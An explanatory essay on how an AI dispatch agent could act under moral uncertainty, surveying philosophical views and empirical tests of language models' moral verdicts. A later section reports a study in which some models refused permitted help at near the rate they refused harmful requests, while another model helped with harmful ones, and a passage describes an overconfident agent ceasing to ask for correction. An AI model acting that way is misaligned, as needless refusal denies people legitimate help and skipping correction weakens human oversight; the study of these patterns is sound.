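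In Thoma's main example, a rescue centre can send its team to only one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50 per cent chance of saving three people, and otherwise it will save nobody. The gamble saves 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 people on average, so a machine that maximises the expected number of lives saved will take it. Thoma thinks a human coordinator could reasonably refuse. The coordinator can value every life equally and still be unwilling to risk saving nobody, especially if such a choice comes up only once in a career.

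A designer who programs every rescue centre faces a different decision, because the chosen policy will apply to many calls. Over 100 such calls, the safe policy saves 100 people. The gamble saves 150 on average, and Thoma puts the chance that it saves fewer than 100 at under half a per cent. Over 10,000 calls, the safe policy saves 10,000 people and the gamble saves about 15,000, usually within 300 either way. Refusing the gamble may be reasonable caution on a single call, but a designer who refuses it on all 10,000 saves about 5,000 fewer people.

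The same reversal occurs when a machine imposes risks. A self-driving car can either stay in its lane, with a 0.3 per cent chance of killing a person stumbling at the roadside, or change lanes, with a 0.1 per cent chance of killing two people in another car. Thoma thinks many drivers would stay in lane to avoid any chance of killing two people. If cars face this choice 100,000 times, staying in lane kills about 300 people and changing lanes kills about 200.

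The designer's argument depends on the size of the risky rescue's advantage. If the risky rescue had only a 34 per cent chance of saving three, it would save 1.02 people on average. Always choosing it would still do worse than the safe policy about 46 per cent of the time over 100 calls, and about 8 per cent over ten thousand. The argument also requires the calls to be independent. If one software fault could make every risky rescue fail, repeating the gamble would not reduce that risk.

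So the same act can look principled to a coordinator and reckless to a designer, even though neither is wrong about the odds. Each rescue has the same odds whatever happens at the others, so a cautious coordinator has no reason of her own to accept the designer's policy. This differs from a traffic jam, where everyone gains if all the cars follow one rule. The designer could let each user set the machine's attitude to risk, which respects reasonable disagreement, but more people would almost certainly die than under a single setting. A single setting, however, gives companies or governments control over choices that individuals used to make.

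Thoma argues that sharing responsibility between users and designers does not remove the conflict. It seems unfair to blame a user for a failed gamble that made sense only across thousands of cases, and equally unfair to blame a designer for deaths caused by respecting users' caution. Somebody has to decide whose perspective counts before anyone can say which setting is justified.

The perspective of the people in the accidents may also help. Suppose there is one person at the first accident and three at the second. A resident who is equally likely to be any of the four has a 25 per cent chance of rescue under the safe policy and a 37.5 per cent chance under the gamble. Even a very cautious resident should prefer the gamble, including for a single call, because she will either live or die. Once the accidents have happened, the person at the first will want the safe policy. But if residents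 are to authorise the policy in advance, their chances of rescue seem a better guide than the coordinator's reluctance to risk saving nobody.

### Cases that nobody approved in advance

A town cannot vote on every call in advance. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) compares the goals that people give to machines with contracts, which also fail to cover every circumstance. A contract to paint a house may say nothing about the windows, but the painter knows not to paint over them, and a court would side with the owner if he did. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that law and culture supply such implied terms, and they want researchers to build machines that can fill gaps in the same way.

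Reading implied terms into an approval would let it cover cases that its wording doesn't mention. If the sickest caller says that a neighbour has already driven him to hospital, the agent does not need a new vote to send the ambulance elsewhere. But implied terms help only where law or custom supplies them, and neither establishes how ten minutes on the floor compares with slightly worse breathing. The parties to a contract can go to court when they disagree about what it implies. A town that lets an agent infer implied terms needs an equivalent body that can overrule the agent.

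Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz are more concerned with gaps that no existing standard fills. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes normative uncertainty, in which a system has yet to learn something about its environment, from normative indeterminacy, in which people have no standard or consensus for it to learn. Data from thousands of past dispatch decisions might reduce the uncertainty, but where no standard exists, people have to create one. The paper proposes that they do so by making commitments at each stage of design and use, and by giving those affected ways to object.

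In the ambulance case, the town would first decide what the agent is for and who has a say. The builders would then decide what information it uses. If they left out waiting time, they would settle the conflict in favour of severity, perhaps without noticing. The people who label its training data might also fill gaps at their own discretion. Testing could then reveal, for instance, that the agent meets its target for average response times while callers who speak little English wait longest.

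Once the agent is in use, people need either "exit", the ability to leave the system, or "voice", the ability to change it. A person having a heart attack cannot switch to another ambulance service, so people served by ambulance dispatch must rely almost entirely on voice. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz want both exit and voice to remain possible. They regard dissent as useful feedback, because a complaint can show that the system's specification is wrong even when the system is doing what its builders intended.

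They think developers should resolve before launch only the gaps that would stop the system from working, and leave the others for those affected to interpret. The ambulance agent would need a default for conflicting calls from the start, but a residents' panel could later work out what "much sicker" means by reviewing real cases. If people still cannot agree, developers should remain open to not building the system. Conflicting calls would then be left to human dispatchers, who have no better rule but can at least explain their decisions to a caller.

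The paper proposes a conceptual framework and does not test it on a working service. The framework's main practical weakness is that well-organised groups tend to use complaint procedures better than people who are old, ill or new to the town. Reviews also come too late for some people. If Bell dies waiting, a better definition of "much sicker" will help only later callers, so the town has a reason to test its rule on invented cases before approving it.

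### When the majority is wrong

Suppose the residents vote that callers over seventy-five must wait until every younger caller has an ambulance. Ito, who is eighty, voted against the rule and lost. The town followed the same procedure as when it approved the queue, but she can reasonably say that her neighbours had no right to do this to her. So approval alone cannot justify a rule. Supporters of authorisation usually answer that a vote is binding only within limits, such as human rights.

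Those limits need a moral defence, so authorisation cannot replace moral argument entirely. But it is easier to defend in the cases that prompted the search for a principled choice, where there are good reasons for going to Ito and good reasons for going to Bell. A majority does no great wrong by preferring either, and the vote is not meant to settle cases where one answer is clearly wrong.

The difficult cases are those where people disagree about whether there is a gap. The rule against older callers is a crude version of the years view, which the agent earlier gave a credence of 0.25. A resident who holds that view may think the vote was about an open question, while Ito thinks it was about whether her life counts equally. A court could hear her challenge, but the judges could not decide it by checking which side got more votes.

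## What an agent needs in order to tolerate moral uncertainty

The judges who hear Ito's challenge may be as unsure of what is right as the residents were, but they still have to rule. A dispatch agent is in the same position, whichever of the five views its builders hold. Tolerating moral uncertainty means acting well without first settling what is right. An agent fails at this if it ignores its doubts or does nothing until they are resolved.

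Between them, the five views imply six capacities that such an agent needs, though each view depends on some more than others.

| Capacity | View that most demands it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Tell moral uncertainty from factual ignorance and from incommensurability | Commitment | A machine that cannot recognise a hard choice cannot hand it over |
| Let stakes count as well as credences | Calculation | A small chance of a grave wrong can outweigh a large chance of a slight one |
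| Act when waiting is worse | Calculation and lottery | Waiting is one more option with a cost, and a draw can end it |
| Keep options open, and defer when that pays | Commitment and authorisation | Both reserve some decisions for people |
| Treat like cases alike over time | Lottery and authorisation | Equal claims need equal odds, and residents approved one policy for everyone |
| Give an account of what it did | Authorisation | People can contest a decision only if they know how the agent reached it |

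Someone who thinks machines cannot decide for reasons would require the least of the machine. They would look for these capacities in the people who build and supervise it, and would want it to defer whenever a case calls for a real decision.

### Recognising the kind of doubt

When the agent hesitates between Ito and Bell, it may lack a fact or a moral answer, or there may be no answer to find. A missing fact is the easiest to deal with, because the agent can ask Bell another question. Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, uses "normative uncertainty" for doubt about what one ought to do. She suggests thinking of it as the part of our uncertainty that a self-driving car cannot resolve, however good its sensors are.

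A single decision can involve both factual and moral doubt. If a self-driving car's camera shows a small blur in the road, the car must treat it as a child or as a cat. What the blur is is a factual question, but how sure the car should be before treating it as a cat depends on the moral question of how bad each mistake would be.

The agent can partly identify the source of its uncertainty by varying the uncertain facts while holding its moral inputs fixed, then doing the reverse. If only the facts change the top option, it should look for more facts. If only the moral inputs change it, more facts will not help. But the agent cannot tell from this result whether it lacks a moral answer or the options are incommensurable, just as it could not tell from a split among Wang's scoring models. It should therefore report that defensible moral inputs lead to different choices, without claiming to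 know why.

Cox also separates normative uncertainty from disagreement and from the problem of getting a machine to do what its users want, both of which people often confuse with it. A driver who chooses her own car's settings has nobody to disagree with but can still be unsure what to choose. In an example Cox takes from a children's television programme, children tell "Daddy Robot" to make sure that they never have to clean their playroom again, and he puts the children in the bin. They knew what they wanted but worded it badly, whereas better wording would not help a town that doesn't know what it wants for Ito and Bell.

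### Letting the stakes count

Some legal scholars argue that people have no right to a human decision, only to the better decision, whether a person or a machine makes it. Cox replies that this right is of little use when nobody knows which decision is better. She also objects to the usual remedy of building the most plausible rule into the machine.

She gives two cases for an automated judge. In the first, its builders have slightly more confidence in a legal theory that allows a ruling for either side than in one that allows only a ruling for the plaintiff. A machine that follows only the theory they favor might rule for the defendant, even though both theories allow a ruling for the plaintiff.

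In the second case, the builders have a credence of 0.9 in a theory under which ruling for the defendant is right and ruling for the plaintiff is a minor mistake. They have a credence of 0.1 in a theory under which ruling for the defendant is a huge mistake. If a minor mistake has a badness of 1 and a huge one has a badness of 100, ruling for the plaintiff has an expected badness of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and ruling for the defendant has an expected badness of 0.1 × 100 = 10.

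Only the second case requires an exchange rate between the theories, which is often unavailable. An agent that cannot compare theories can still avoid an option that is worse on one theory and better on none. An agent that follows a single built-in theory can fail to meet even this modest requirement.

### When to ask and when to act

Suppose an agent is 60 per cent sure that option P is right and 40 per cent sure that option Q is, and that a wrong choice does 10 units of harm either way. If it acts on P at once, the expected harm is 0.4 × 10 = 4. It could instead ask a person who is right 90 per cent of the time, but the delay would do 1 unit of harm. The expected harm of following her answer is 0.1 × 10 + 1 = 2, so the agent should ask. If the delay did 3 units of harm, asking would be as bad as acting at once, and if it did more, the agent should act at once.

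The limit is the improvement in reliability multiplied by the harm from a mistake: (0.9 − 0.6) × 10 = 3. If a mistake caused 100 units of harm, the agent could accept a delay that caused up to 30. If a mistake caused only 2 units, even a delay that caused 1 would be too much.

The person may also fail to answer. Suppose the agent waits for a period, at a loss of 1, and then acts on P if it has heard nothing. The total loss is 2 if she answers and 1 + 4 = 5 if she doesn't. Asking is then better than acting at once only if she answers more than a third of the time. A town that tells its agent to ask a supervisor, but has no supervisor on duty at night, may be worse off than one that lets the agent act.

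Sometimes the agent can ask without delaying action. If the first two minutes of the drive are the same for Ito and Bell, the ambulance can set off while a dispatcher considers the case. An agent that looks for such steps gets the benefit of deferring while losing much less time. The same reasoning favours a reversible action over an irreversible one if the two are otherwise about equally good.

An overconfident agent that relied on this calculation would stop asking in the cases where it most needed correction. Suppose the agent is 95 per cent sure of P and its mistakes are independent of the person's. If she said Q, P would still be more likely to be right, by about 68 to 32 per cent. Her answer could not change the agent's choice, so the agent would see no reason to ask, even if asking had no downside. To guard against this, the town could require the agent to ask about some grave choices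 however sure it is.

The example also assumes that the person can be "right 90 per cent of the time", which makes sense for a diagnosis but is hard to check for a moral question. The role of her answer differs across the five views. On the calculation view, it is evidence. On Chang's view, when options are on a par, there is no right answer for her to report, so the agent needs her commitment instead. On the authorisation view, her answer counts because she has the authority to give it, even if she is no more reliable than the agent. If Ito's and Bell's claims are exactly equal, a supporter of lotteries would see no reason to ask her.

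Cox describes a related choice, how much to decide at once, which she calls the scope of choice. A family can fix a meal plan for the week or decide each evening what to eat. Deciding each evening requires less information and lets the family respond to what it learns. A machine with a fixed objective settles thousands of cases in advance. Cox thinks this is probably unavoidable for self-driving cars, which have no time to deliberate, but less suitable for courts, whose purpose may include confronting hard cases.

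Cox takes encouragement from what computer scientists call assistance games, in which a machine tries to achieve a person's objective but is initially unsure what it is, so it acts cautiously and asks questions. This narrows the scope of choice, but only while a person is there to answer. Cox objects to the way engineers usually treat a person's choices as evidence of her objectives, because what people choose often differs from what they want on reflection. She cites her own weekly screen-time reports as an example.

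### Treating like cases alike over time

An agent that reconsiders each decision can undo its own work. Suppose a third caller, Ms Cole, is twenty, rang at 9:05, and is less ill than Ito or Bell. The three views from the earlier calculation now rank the callers as follows.

| View | Credence | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queue | 0.40 | Ito | Cole | Bell |
| Harm | 0.35 | Bell | Ito | Cole |
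| Years | 0.25 | Cole | Bell | Ito |

Suppose the agent compares callers two at a time and goes to the one more likely to have the stronger claim. The probability is 0.60 that Bell has a stronger claim than Ito, 0.65 that Cole has a stronger claim than Bell, and 0.75 that Ito has a stronger claim than Cole. An ambulance on its way to Ito would turn round for Bell, then for Cole, then for Ito again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that choosing the option most likely to be right can produce such cycles, which can lead to a series of choices certain to be worse than an alternative. The agent could avoid this by comparing all three callers at once and changing course only when it learns something new.

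An agent can also be inconsistent because its decision depends on whether it settles each condition separately or the whole case at once. Suppose Ito, who called earlier, keeps her place ahead of Bell only if waiting gives her a claim and the difference in severity is small. The agent gives equal credence to three positions. The first accepts both conditions and favours Ito. The second accepts only that waiting gives her a claim, and the third accepts only that the difference is small, so both favour Bell. If the agent settles each condition separately, it accepts both by two to one and goes to Ito, but if it settles the whole case at once, it goes to Bell by the same margin.

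Two agents with identical beliefs could therefore treat identical callers differently if one decides by question and the other by case. Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this paradox for courts with several judges. Cox suggests that it can also arise for a single judge, who is confident about the outcome but finds that the opinion "won't write". No general argument shows whether an agent should decide by question or by case, but one that switches between the two cannot justify treating identical callers differently.

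People can be treated alike and still get different results, since a fair draw gives callers with equal claims only the same odds. Consistency also doesn't justify keeping a rule that people have found to be mistaken. If a town improves its rule in June, it will treat callers in July differently from those in May, and it can give a reason for the difference.

### Doubt about how to handle doubt

An agent with several moral theories needs a rule for combining them, but it may also be unsure which rule is right. It might have a credence of 0.6 that it should add up the theories' weighted scores and 0.4 that it should follow the theory it finds most likely. To handle that doubt, it needs a further rule, but it may be unsure about that rule too, and this regress may never end.

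Tarsney argues in *Metanormative Regress* that at least one rule must bind agents whatever they believe about it. Suppose instead that a rule binds an agent only if she believes it. She cannot then rationally act on a rule she doubts without taking her doubt into account, and she needs a higher rule to do that. If she has doubts at every level, no rule ever permits her to act, so rational choice is impossible for her, which Tarsney finds unacceptable.

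Tarsney stops the regress with the enkratic principle, which is roughly that a rational person acts in line with her own beliefs about what she ought to do. She would be irrational to violate it even if she had good grounds for rejecting it, but her moral beliefs still affect what it is rational for her to do. A critic could call the principle arbitrary because it gets no support from the agent's own beliefs. Tarsney replies that some such principle is unavoidable, and that his also has support that does not depend on the regress.

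According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Andrew Sepielli (2014) argues that an agent who can never account for all her doubts may still do better by accounting for more of them.

Philip Trammell (2021) shows that, under moderately strong assumptions, competing rules' evaluations of the options converge as the agent moves to higher levels. The agent can then be certain which option is best while still unsure which rule is right.

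A toy example shows how this could happen. Suppose one rule puts Bell 2.2 points above Ito, and another puts Ito 0.4 points above Bell. At the next level, one method gives the first rule 70 per cent of the weight, and another gives it 50 per cent. Bell's lead is 0.7 × 2.2 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 1.42 points under the first method and 0.5 × 2.2 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.9 points under the second, so he is now ahead under both. Applying the same weights again changes these leads to about 1.26 and 1.16.

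The figures converge because every method averages the scores from the level below. If one method at each level gave all the weight to a single rule, the disagreement could continue forever. The example also requires scores on a common scale, which rival moral theories often lack. Sepielli's response requires less and suits a working agent better, because the agent can check a few plausible methods and treat the case as settled if they agree.

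In software, the regress always stops at a top-level procedure that a programmer wrote to run regardless of the agent's credences. This explains how the agent can act, but someone still has to justify the procedure.

### The view that moral uncertainty changes nothing

Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman reject the search for such rules. They hold that what a person ought to do depends on the true moral principles and on her beliefs or evidence about the facts, but not on her uncertainty about morality. Tarsney illustrates how strict this view is with an example. If eating factory-farmed meat is in fact permissible and slightly better for the eater, then a person ought to eat it even if she has compelling arguments that it is almost certainly a serious wrong.

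According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's summary, Weatherson objects to the motive behind moral hedging, which is to do the right thing, whatever it turns out to be. He thinks this is a fetish about rightness, and that a good person cares about what actually matters, such as another person's suffering. Harman argues that if what people ought to do depended on their moral beliefs, moral ignorance would excuse wrongdoing, and she denies that it does.

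Weatherson's objection is weaker against machines, since a town can want a reliable ambulance service without caring whether the software has admirable motives. Harman's point applies to machines better. If builders gave a high credence to a theory on which some callers' lives count for less, calculating carefully from that credence would not excuse the result.

Critics reply that people have to decide somehow, with only their uncertain beliefs to guide them. Abelard Podgorski (2020) adds that ignoring moral beliefs can lead someone to choose an act that she is certain is morally worse than another. An invented case shows how. A donor is unsure whether only human lives count or only animal lives do, and gives each theory a credence of 0.5. Fund A will save ten people if the animal theory is true, and nobody otherwise. Fund B will save one person if the human theory is true, and one animal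 if the animal theory is true. (The funds' managers know which theory is true.)

Suppose the human theory is in fact true. If the donor's moral uncertainty is irrelevant, she should count only human lives, weighted by the probability she gives each outcome. Fund A then saves 0.5 × 10 = 5 people on average, and Fund B saves 0.5. Yet she can be certain that Fund B is morally better, because Fund A saves nobody if the human theory is true, and if the animal theory is true, it saves only people, who don't count on that theory.

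The larger difficulty for the builders of a dispatch agent is that they can't work out what the true principles are from an instruction to follow them. The view is more useful as a warning that an agent can handle its uncertainty well and still do wrong.

### Whether a reason for the procedure is enough

That warning bears on the main disagreement between the views, which is whether a procedure-level reason is enough. Supporters of lotteries and of authorisation think it can be. Chang thinks that a choice between options on a par needs more than that, and that a commitment creates the further reason for one option. The calculation view seems to offer option-level reasons, but in close cases the option it selects depends on credences and scales for which the builders have at best a procedure-level reason. The sceptic about machines requires reasons that move the chooser, and Weatherson and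 Harman appeal to the reasons that actually exist.

Bell can correctly object that a reason for the method does not explain why he lost, because it would have been just as good a reason if he had won. But if neither claim is stronger, no further explanation exists, and a human dispatcher could not give one either. Anyone who insists on a reason for choosing one option over the other must therefore call the dispatcher's choice arbitrary too, even if she commits to it.

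A choice can also be wrong without being arbitrary. If Bell's claim was in fact much stronger, a fair draw wronged him, even if the agent had good reason to think the claims were close. Weatherson and Harman mainly ask whether the agent did what it ought to have done. A procedure-level reason cannot guarantee that it did, but it can show that the choice was not arbitrary.

The reason still has to be a good one. The agent should turn to it only after using the option-level reasons it has, and the loser should have grounds to accept it. It would be a bad sign if a procedure worked only while the town kept it secret from Bell.

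### Giving an account of the choice

Cox argues that conscientious judges often have to keep such a secret. Opponents of automated judges say that machines cannot explain their decisions properly. They want what Cox calls an aligned explanation, in which the reasons that justify the decision are also the reasons that produced it. A complex model may be too intricate for anyone to follow, or may rely on patterns that make no intuitive sense. Engineers can build a simpler model to explain the complex one, but critics object that the simpler model is only an approximation.

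Cox invents a lawsuit to test whether judges do better. Turner, a security researcher, sees an empty self-driving car heading out of control for a crowded junction. She hacks it and makes it swerve, which saves the crowd but injures Primo, a cyclist, who sues her. The judge divides his confidence equally between two legal theories. Under one, Turner must pay, because nobody may use a person merely as a means of saving others. Under the other, public necessity is a complete defence. Each theory implies that its answer is obvious and that the opposite ruling would be a serious wrong.

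Since the credences and the stakes are equal, Cox thinks the judge may rationally toss a coin. He tosses one, and it comes up for Turner. If he mentions the coin in his opinion, however, he issues a different ruling. That ruling would be wrong on both theories, because on both the case is not a toss-up. He is sure only that he should not issue that ruling, so he gives the second theory's reasons and leaves out the coin. Those reasons may be good, but they do not explain how he reached his decision.

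Cox argues that the same thing happens in less artificial cases, such as when a judge breaks a tie by asking which party can better bear the loss, or weighs unequal credences and stakes. Judges who respond rationally to normative uncertainty will not generally give aligned explanations, so she concludes that a machine's inability to give one is no reason to prefer a human judge. She says that anyone uneasy about the machine should be uneasy about the judge too, but she does not conclude that machines owe people no explanation.

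Cox's argument depends on a special feature of courts. A judge's opinion is part of his ruling and guides later cases, so mentioning the coin changes what he has done. A dispatch agent's record does not change where it sent the ambulance, and if the town has approved a random draw for close calls, the agent can report the draw without condemning its own decision. Cox considers the reply that her judge might adopt a third theory that permits the coin, and answers that such theories cannot be made to fit every case. A town that adopts its rule in advance does not need to adjust a theory to fit the case.

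So people can reasonably demand more candour from a dispatch agent than Cox's judge can offer. The agent should record the reasons it considered on each side and, separately, what settled the choice. If a random draw sent the ambulance to Ito, the agent should not tell Bell that Ito got it because she had waited longer. Bell would learn the wrong lesson about future calls and would not know to check the odds of the draw. Cox herself notes that misaligned explanations give poor guidance and can hide unequal treatment.

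Demanding proof that the agent chose correctly would be unreasonable, because no person could provide it in a close case either. The agent's own report may be inaccurate, so an auditor needs a way to check it against what the agent did.

### What two companies ask of their models

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, asks them to treat moral questions as open and to spread their confidence over several views instead of adopting one fixed theory. It also sets a strong default towards conventional behaviour and a short list of limits that no argument may override. If a model has serious doubts about a task, Anthropic prefers that it raise concerns or decline rather than take drastic action on its own initiative.

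The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec rely more on an order of authority among the company, the developers who build on its models, and users. Under the Spec, a model should by default describe the main positions on contested moral questions fairly without promoting one, but it should not pretend to be neutral about violations of fundamental rights. When a request is unclear, the model should weigh the harm a wrong guess could do against the inconvenience of asking, the same comparison as in the deferral example.

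Anthropic's document is closer to the calculation view, although it sets no credences or exchange rates and limits the model's judgement. OpenAI's is closer to the authorisation view. Both let the model ask or decline, but declining is little help to a dispatch agent with two people waiting. OpenAI's scheme also gives authority to the company, its developers and its users, and Bell, who is waiting for the ambulance, may be none of these.

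## Whether present language models answer from reasons, habit or chance

Anthropic and OpenAI can write down how their models should handle moral doubt, but only tests can show what the models do. Suppose the town builds its dispatch agent on a language model. The agent reads the notes on both calls and sends the ambulance to Bell, adding that his breathing makes his case more urgent. It may have chosen Bell because of the facts about the callers, which would count as answering from reasons in a minimal sense that leaves aside whether machines can really have them. It may instead have followed a habit, such as naming the second caller it reads about, or it may have chosen by chance, and another run would have sent the ambulance to Ito.

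### How a model arrives at a verdict

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses the text so far to score every token that could come next, and a formula converts the scores into probabilities. The software usually picks the next token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. It then adds the token to the text and repeats the process.

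If the only possible answers are "Ito" and "Bell", the formula is:

probability of "Ito" = e^(Ito's score ÷ T) ÷ (e^(Ito's score ÷ T) + e^(Bell's score ÷ T))

T is the temperature, a setting the operator chooses. Suppose the model gives "Ito" a score of 2.0 and "Bell" a score of 1.6.

| Temperature | Chance of "Ito" | Chance of "Bell" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
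| 2 | 55% | 45% |

Changing the temperature never makes Bell the more likely winner, but it greatly changes how often he wins. At temperature zero, the software always takes the token with the highest score instead of drawing one at random, so Ito wins every time.

Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2026), in *Dropouts in Confidence*, read moral verdicts from such scores. They described self-driving cars with failed brakes to 32 openly available models and asked which of two paths each car should take. They began each answer with the word "Case" and compared the scores for "1" and "2", which together held about 98 per cent of the probability. They found that even models whose verdicts were close to people's could give substantial probability to both answers, so the final decision can depend heavily on how the operator samples the answer.

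This method suits models that answer at once. Many newer models write out their reasoning first, and chance can then affect the answer long before the model gives it. Suppose a model has a 60 per cent chance of starting with severity, after which it names Bell 99 per cent of the time, and a 40 per cent chance of starting with the queue, after which it names Ito 99 per cent of the time. In any single run, the model looks almost certain by the time it answers, but over many runs it names Bell only about 60 per cent of the time.

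### Why a varying verdict is not a lottery

A lottery needs probabilities that somebody has chosen and can defend, but nobody chose the odds of 60 to 40 in the example. They came from scores that training produced and a temperature that the operator may have set for other purposes. If the operator raised the temperature from 0.5 to 1 to make the agent's messages less repetitive, Bell's chance of an ambulance would rise from 31 to 40 per cent, although his claim had not changed.

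The town could instead ask the model to pick a number from 1 to 100 and send the ambulance to Ito if it is 50 or lower. But the philosopher Seth Lazar warns that models strongly favour particular numbers because those numbers are common in their training data. His July 2026 review for the Cosmos Institute, *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, gives this as a reason not to ask models for numerical ratings, and the same reason applies equally to random numbers. For a fair draw, the agent should call a separate random-number generator.

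Setting the temperature to zero makes the verdict repeatable, but it doesn't supply a reason for it. If Bell's score is ahead by 0.01 only because his notes came second, he will win every time the notes are read in that order. The verdict then depends on the order of the notes, just as it would under the first-item rule.

Combining many runs has the same limitation. If single runs choose Bell 60 per cent of the time, a majority vote over 101 runs will choose him about 98 per cent of the time. Lazar asks whether the model's true answer is the result of a single run or of the vote. He expects repeated sampling to produce a fairly coherent moral agent soon, even while single runs vary. That may be so, but if the 60 per cent came from the order of the notes, the vote only makes that effect more reliable.

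### Three tests

To tell whether a language model answers from reasons, habit or chance, a tester has to run it many times on varied versions of the same case. If the model answers from reasons, its verdict should stay the same when only the wording or the order of the options changes, shift when a morally relevant fact changes, and match the reasons the model gives.

| What controls the verdict | Wording or order changes | A relevant fact changes | Reasons given |
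|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons | The verdict holds | The verdict shifts in the right direction | They cite the facts that move the verdict |
| Habit | The verdict may follow the change | The verdict hardly moves | They may cite facts that made no difference |
| Chance | The verdict varies even if nothing changes | The odds stay the same | They fit whichever verdict came up |

Real models will mix reasons, habit and chance. A model might respond to a large difference in severity but follow the order of the notes when the difference is small. If its verdict in a close case changes with the order, something irrelevant decided the case, but that doesn't prove the model misjudged the claims, since neither may be stronger.

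Julia Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, published a roadmap for tests of this kind in *Nature* in 2026. Joshua May, a philosopher who worked on it, explained its central distinction to UAB Reporter (2026). A model performs well if it produces morally appropriate answers, but it is competent only if those answers rest on morally relevant considerations. May doesn't believe present systems are competent in this sense, though he thinks future ones might be.

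### Changing the words

The roadmap describes a case in which models gave different, and even opposite, answers to identical questions depending on whether they had to write a brief answer or choose from a list. The moral problem was the same, so the format must have influenced at least one of the answers. Haas and colleagues therefore want testers to present each scenario in several wordings and formats.

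Averaging results across different orders of the options can hide the effect of order. Suppose the agent chooses Bell in 90 per cent of runs when his notes come second and in 30 per cent when they come first. A tester who used only one order would find a clear preference for either Bell or Ito, depending on the order used. Averaging the two gives 60 per cent for Bell, which looks like a slight preference for him. An agent that always chose the second caller would average exactly 50 per cent, the same as one that tossed a coin. Reversing the order in half the runs is good practice, but the tester should also report the results for each order separately.

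Adding irrelevant detail to a case should not change the verdict either. In a 2025 study of only twelve cases, Lazar and colleagues added morally irrelevant material and found that models then did worse relative to people. His laboratory later built a set of 1,000 cases and had models list the morally relevant features of each. When it surrounded the cases with noise, distractions or the transcript of an unrelated chat, the lists stayed much the same, except for those of one very small model, which the noise completely disrupted.

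This is encouraging for a dispatch agent, which would have to find the important facts in a long, confused call. But Lazar acknowledges that the test may be too easy to separate good models from very good ones. The test also compared lists of features rather than verdicts, so a model could correctly list Bell's breathing every time and still choose whichever caller came second.

### Changing a fact that matters

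Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but not if the lie protects a surprise party. Whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. Haas and colleagues propose test questions in which many details of both kinds, relevant and irrelevant, can be replaced, so that a tester can see whether a model's answer depends only on the relevant ones. They also want new and strange cases, such as one in which artificial insemination makes a man both father and half-brother to the same child, because the standard dilemmas and what experts wrote about them are already in models' training data.

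Lazar describes a study, *Blind Refusal*, that applied a similar test to rules. He and two colleagues asked models for help getting round a rule. In some cases the rule was unjust, absurd or illegitimate, and helping would have harmed nobody. In others, refusing was clearly right. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in both. Grok, from xAI, had the opposite fault and helped with many obviously harmful requests as well as harmless ones. Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini distinguished the cases better.

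The refusal rate hardly changes with the quality of the rule, which looks like habit. Some of the refusals may still have been defensible, since people can disagree about which rules are bad enough to evade. Lazar thinks the pattern comes from how companies train the models, not from a limit on what the models could do, and for the GPT models he blames OpenAI's Model Spec.

Gradual changes give a finer test. Suppose a tester writes seven versions of Bell's notes, from mild breathlessness to a stopped heart, and pairs each with the same notes on Ito. As Bell gets sicker, the share of runs that choose him should never fall. Lazar, Elena Ajayi and Angelica Chowdhury built 100 such ladders from short statements, each with seven rungs, and compared every rung with 30 other statements. They ran each comparison 20 times and reversed the order in half the runs. The expected pattern held in about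 10 per cent of cases for GLM 4.5 Base, a model that had not had its final training, and in 70 to 80 per cent for the best models. (Lazar's text calls the score the percentage of violations, but he treats a higher score as better.)

Some of the remaining failures may be noise, because 20 runs is a small sample. If a model's true rate of choosing Bell is 60 per cent on one rung and 65 per cent on the next, the measured rates will be in the wrong order nearly a third of the time. Lazar suggests another explanation. The models were most coherent about subjects close to those covered in their safety training, and he suspects that on other subjects they fall back on the mixed attitudes in their original training data, though he has not yet tested this. If he is right, a model that answers familiar dilemmas from something like reasons could still answer an unusual emergency call from habit or chance.

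### When a model's principles conflict

Companies train models partly on pairs of answers that people or other programs have compared. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) studied how much discretion those people and programs have when they compare answers. They took two public collections of answer pairs and had GPT-4o judge each pair against 21 principles, one at a time. A pair shows consensus if at least one principle favours one answer and none favours the other, conflict if two principles favour different answers, and indifference if no principle favours either.

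Between 15 and 20 per cent of the pairs involved a conflict, and the rest involved either a consensus or indifference. Buyl and colleagues call a choice arbitrary if it goes against a consensus. This table gives the percentage of arbitrary choices, leaving out pairs on which the chooser had no preference.

| Who chose between the answers | Anthropic's collection | Peking University's collection |
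|---|---|---|
| People | 28.9 | 14.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.1 | 48.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 8.0 | 58.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6 | 7.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3 | 6.9 |
| GPT-4o | 0.7 | 0.9 |

Tossing a coin would score about 50 per cent, so Llama 3 8B, a small model, went against the principles in Anthropic's collection more often than a coin would have. Chance alone would not produce this result so consistently, so the model probably chose answers with some feature that the worse answers tended to share. GPT-4o's scores are less impressive than they look, because GPT-4o also labelled which answers fit the principles better. All of these models are now old, and we can infer little about their successors from these figures.

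Buyl and colleagues also use "arbitrary" in a narrower sense than "without a reason". Their measure counts a choice that goes against all 21 principles as arbitrary, even if the person had a good reason that isn't on the list. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) suggests that many such choices are better described as misreading or ignoring the principles. Someone who picks between two conflicting principles for no reason has also chosen arbitrarily, but the measure doesn't count that choice.

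Buyl and colleagues measured how often each principle wins when it conflicts with each of the others. If "avoid harm" beats "be helpful" 90 per cent of the time, the chooser seems to rank it higher. If it wins half the time, that could mean the chooser is choosing at random or weighing each case on its facts. They found that reward models, which engineers train to predict people's comparisons, could copy people's priorities closely, but the priorities of GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed noticeably from people's.

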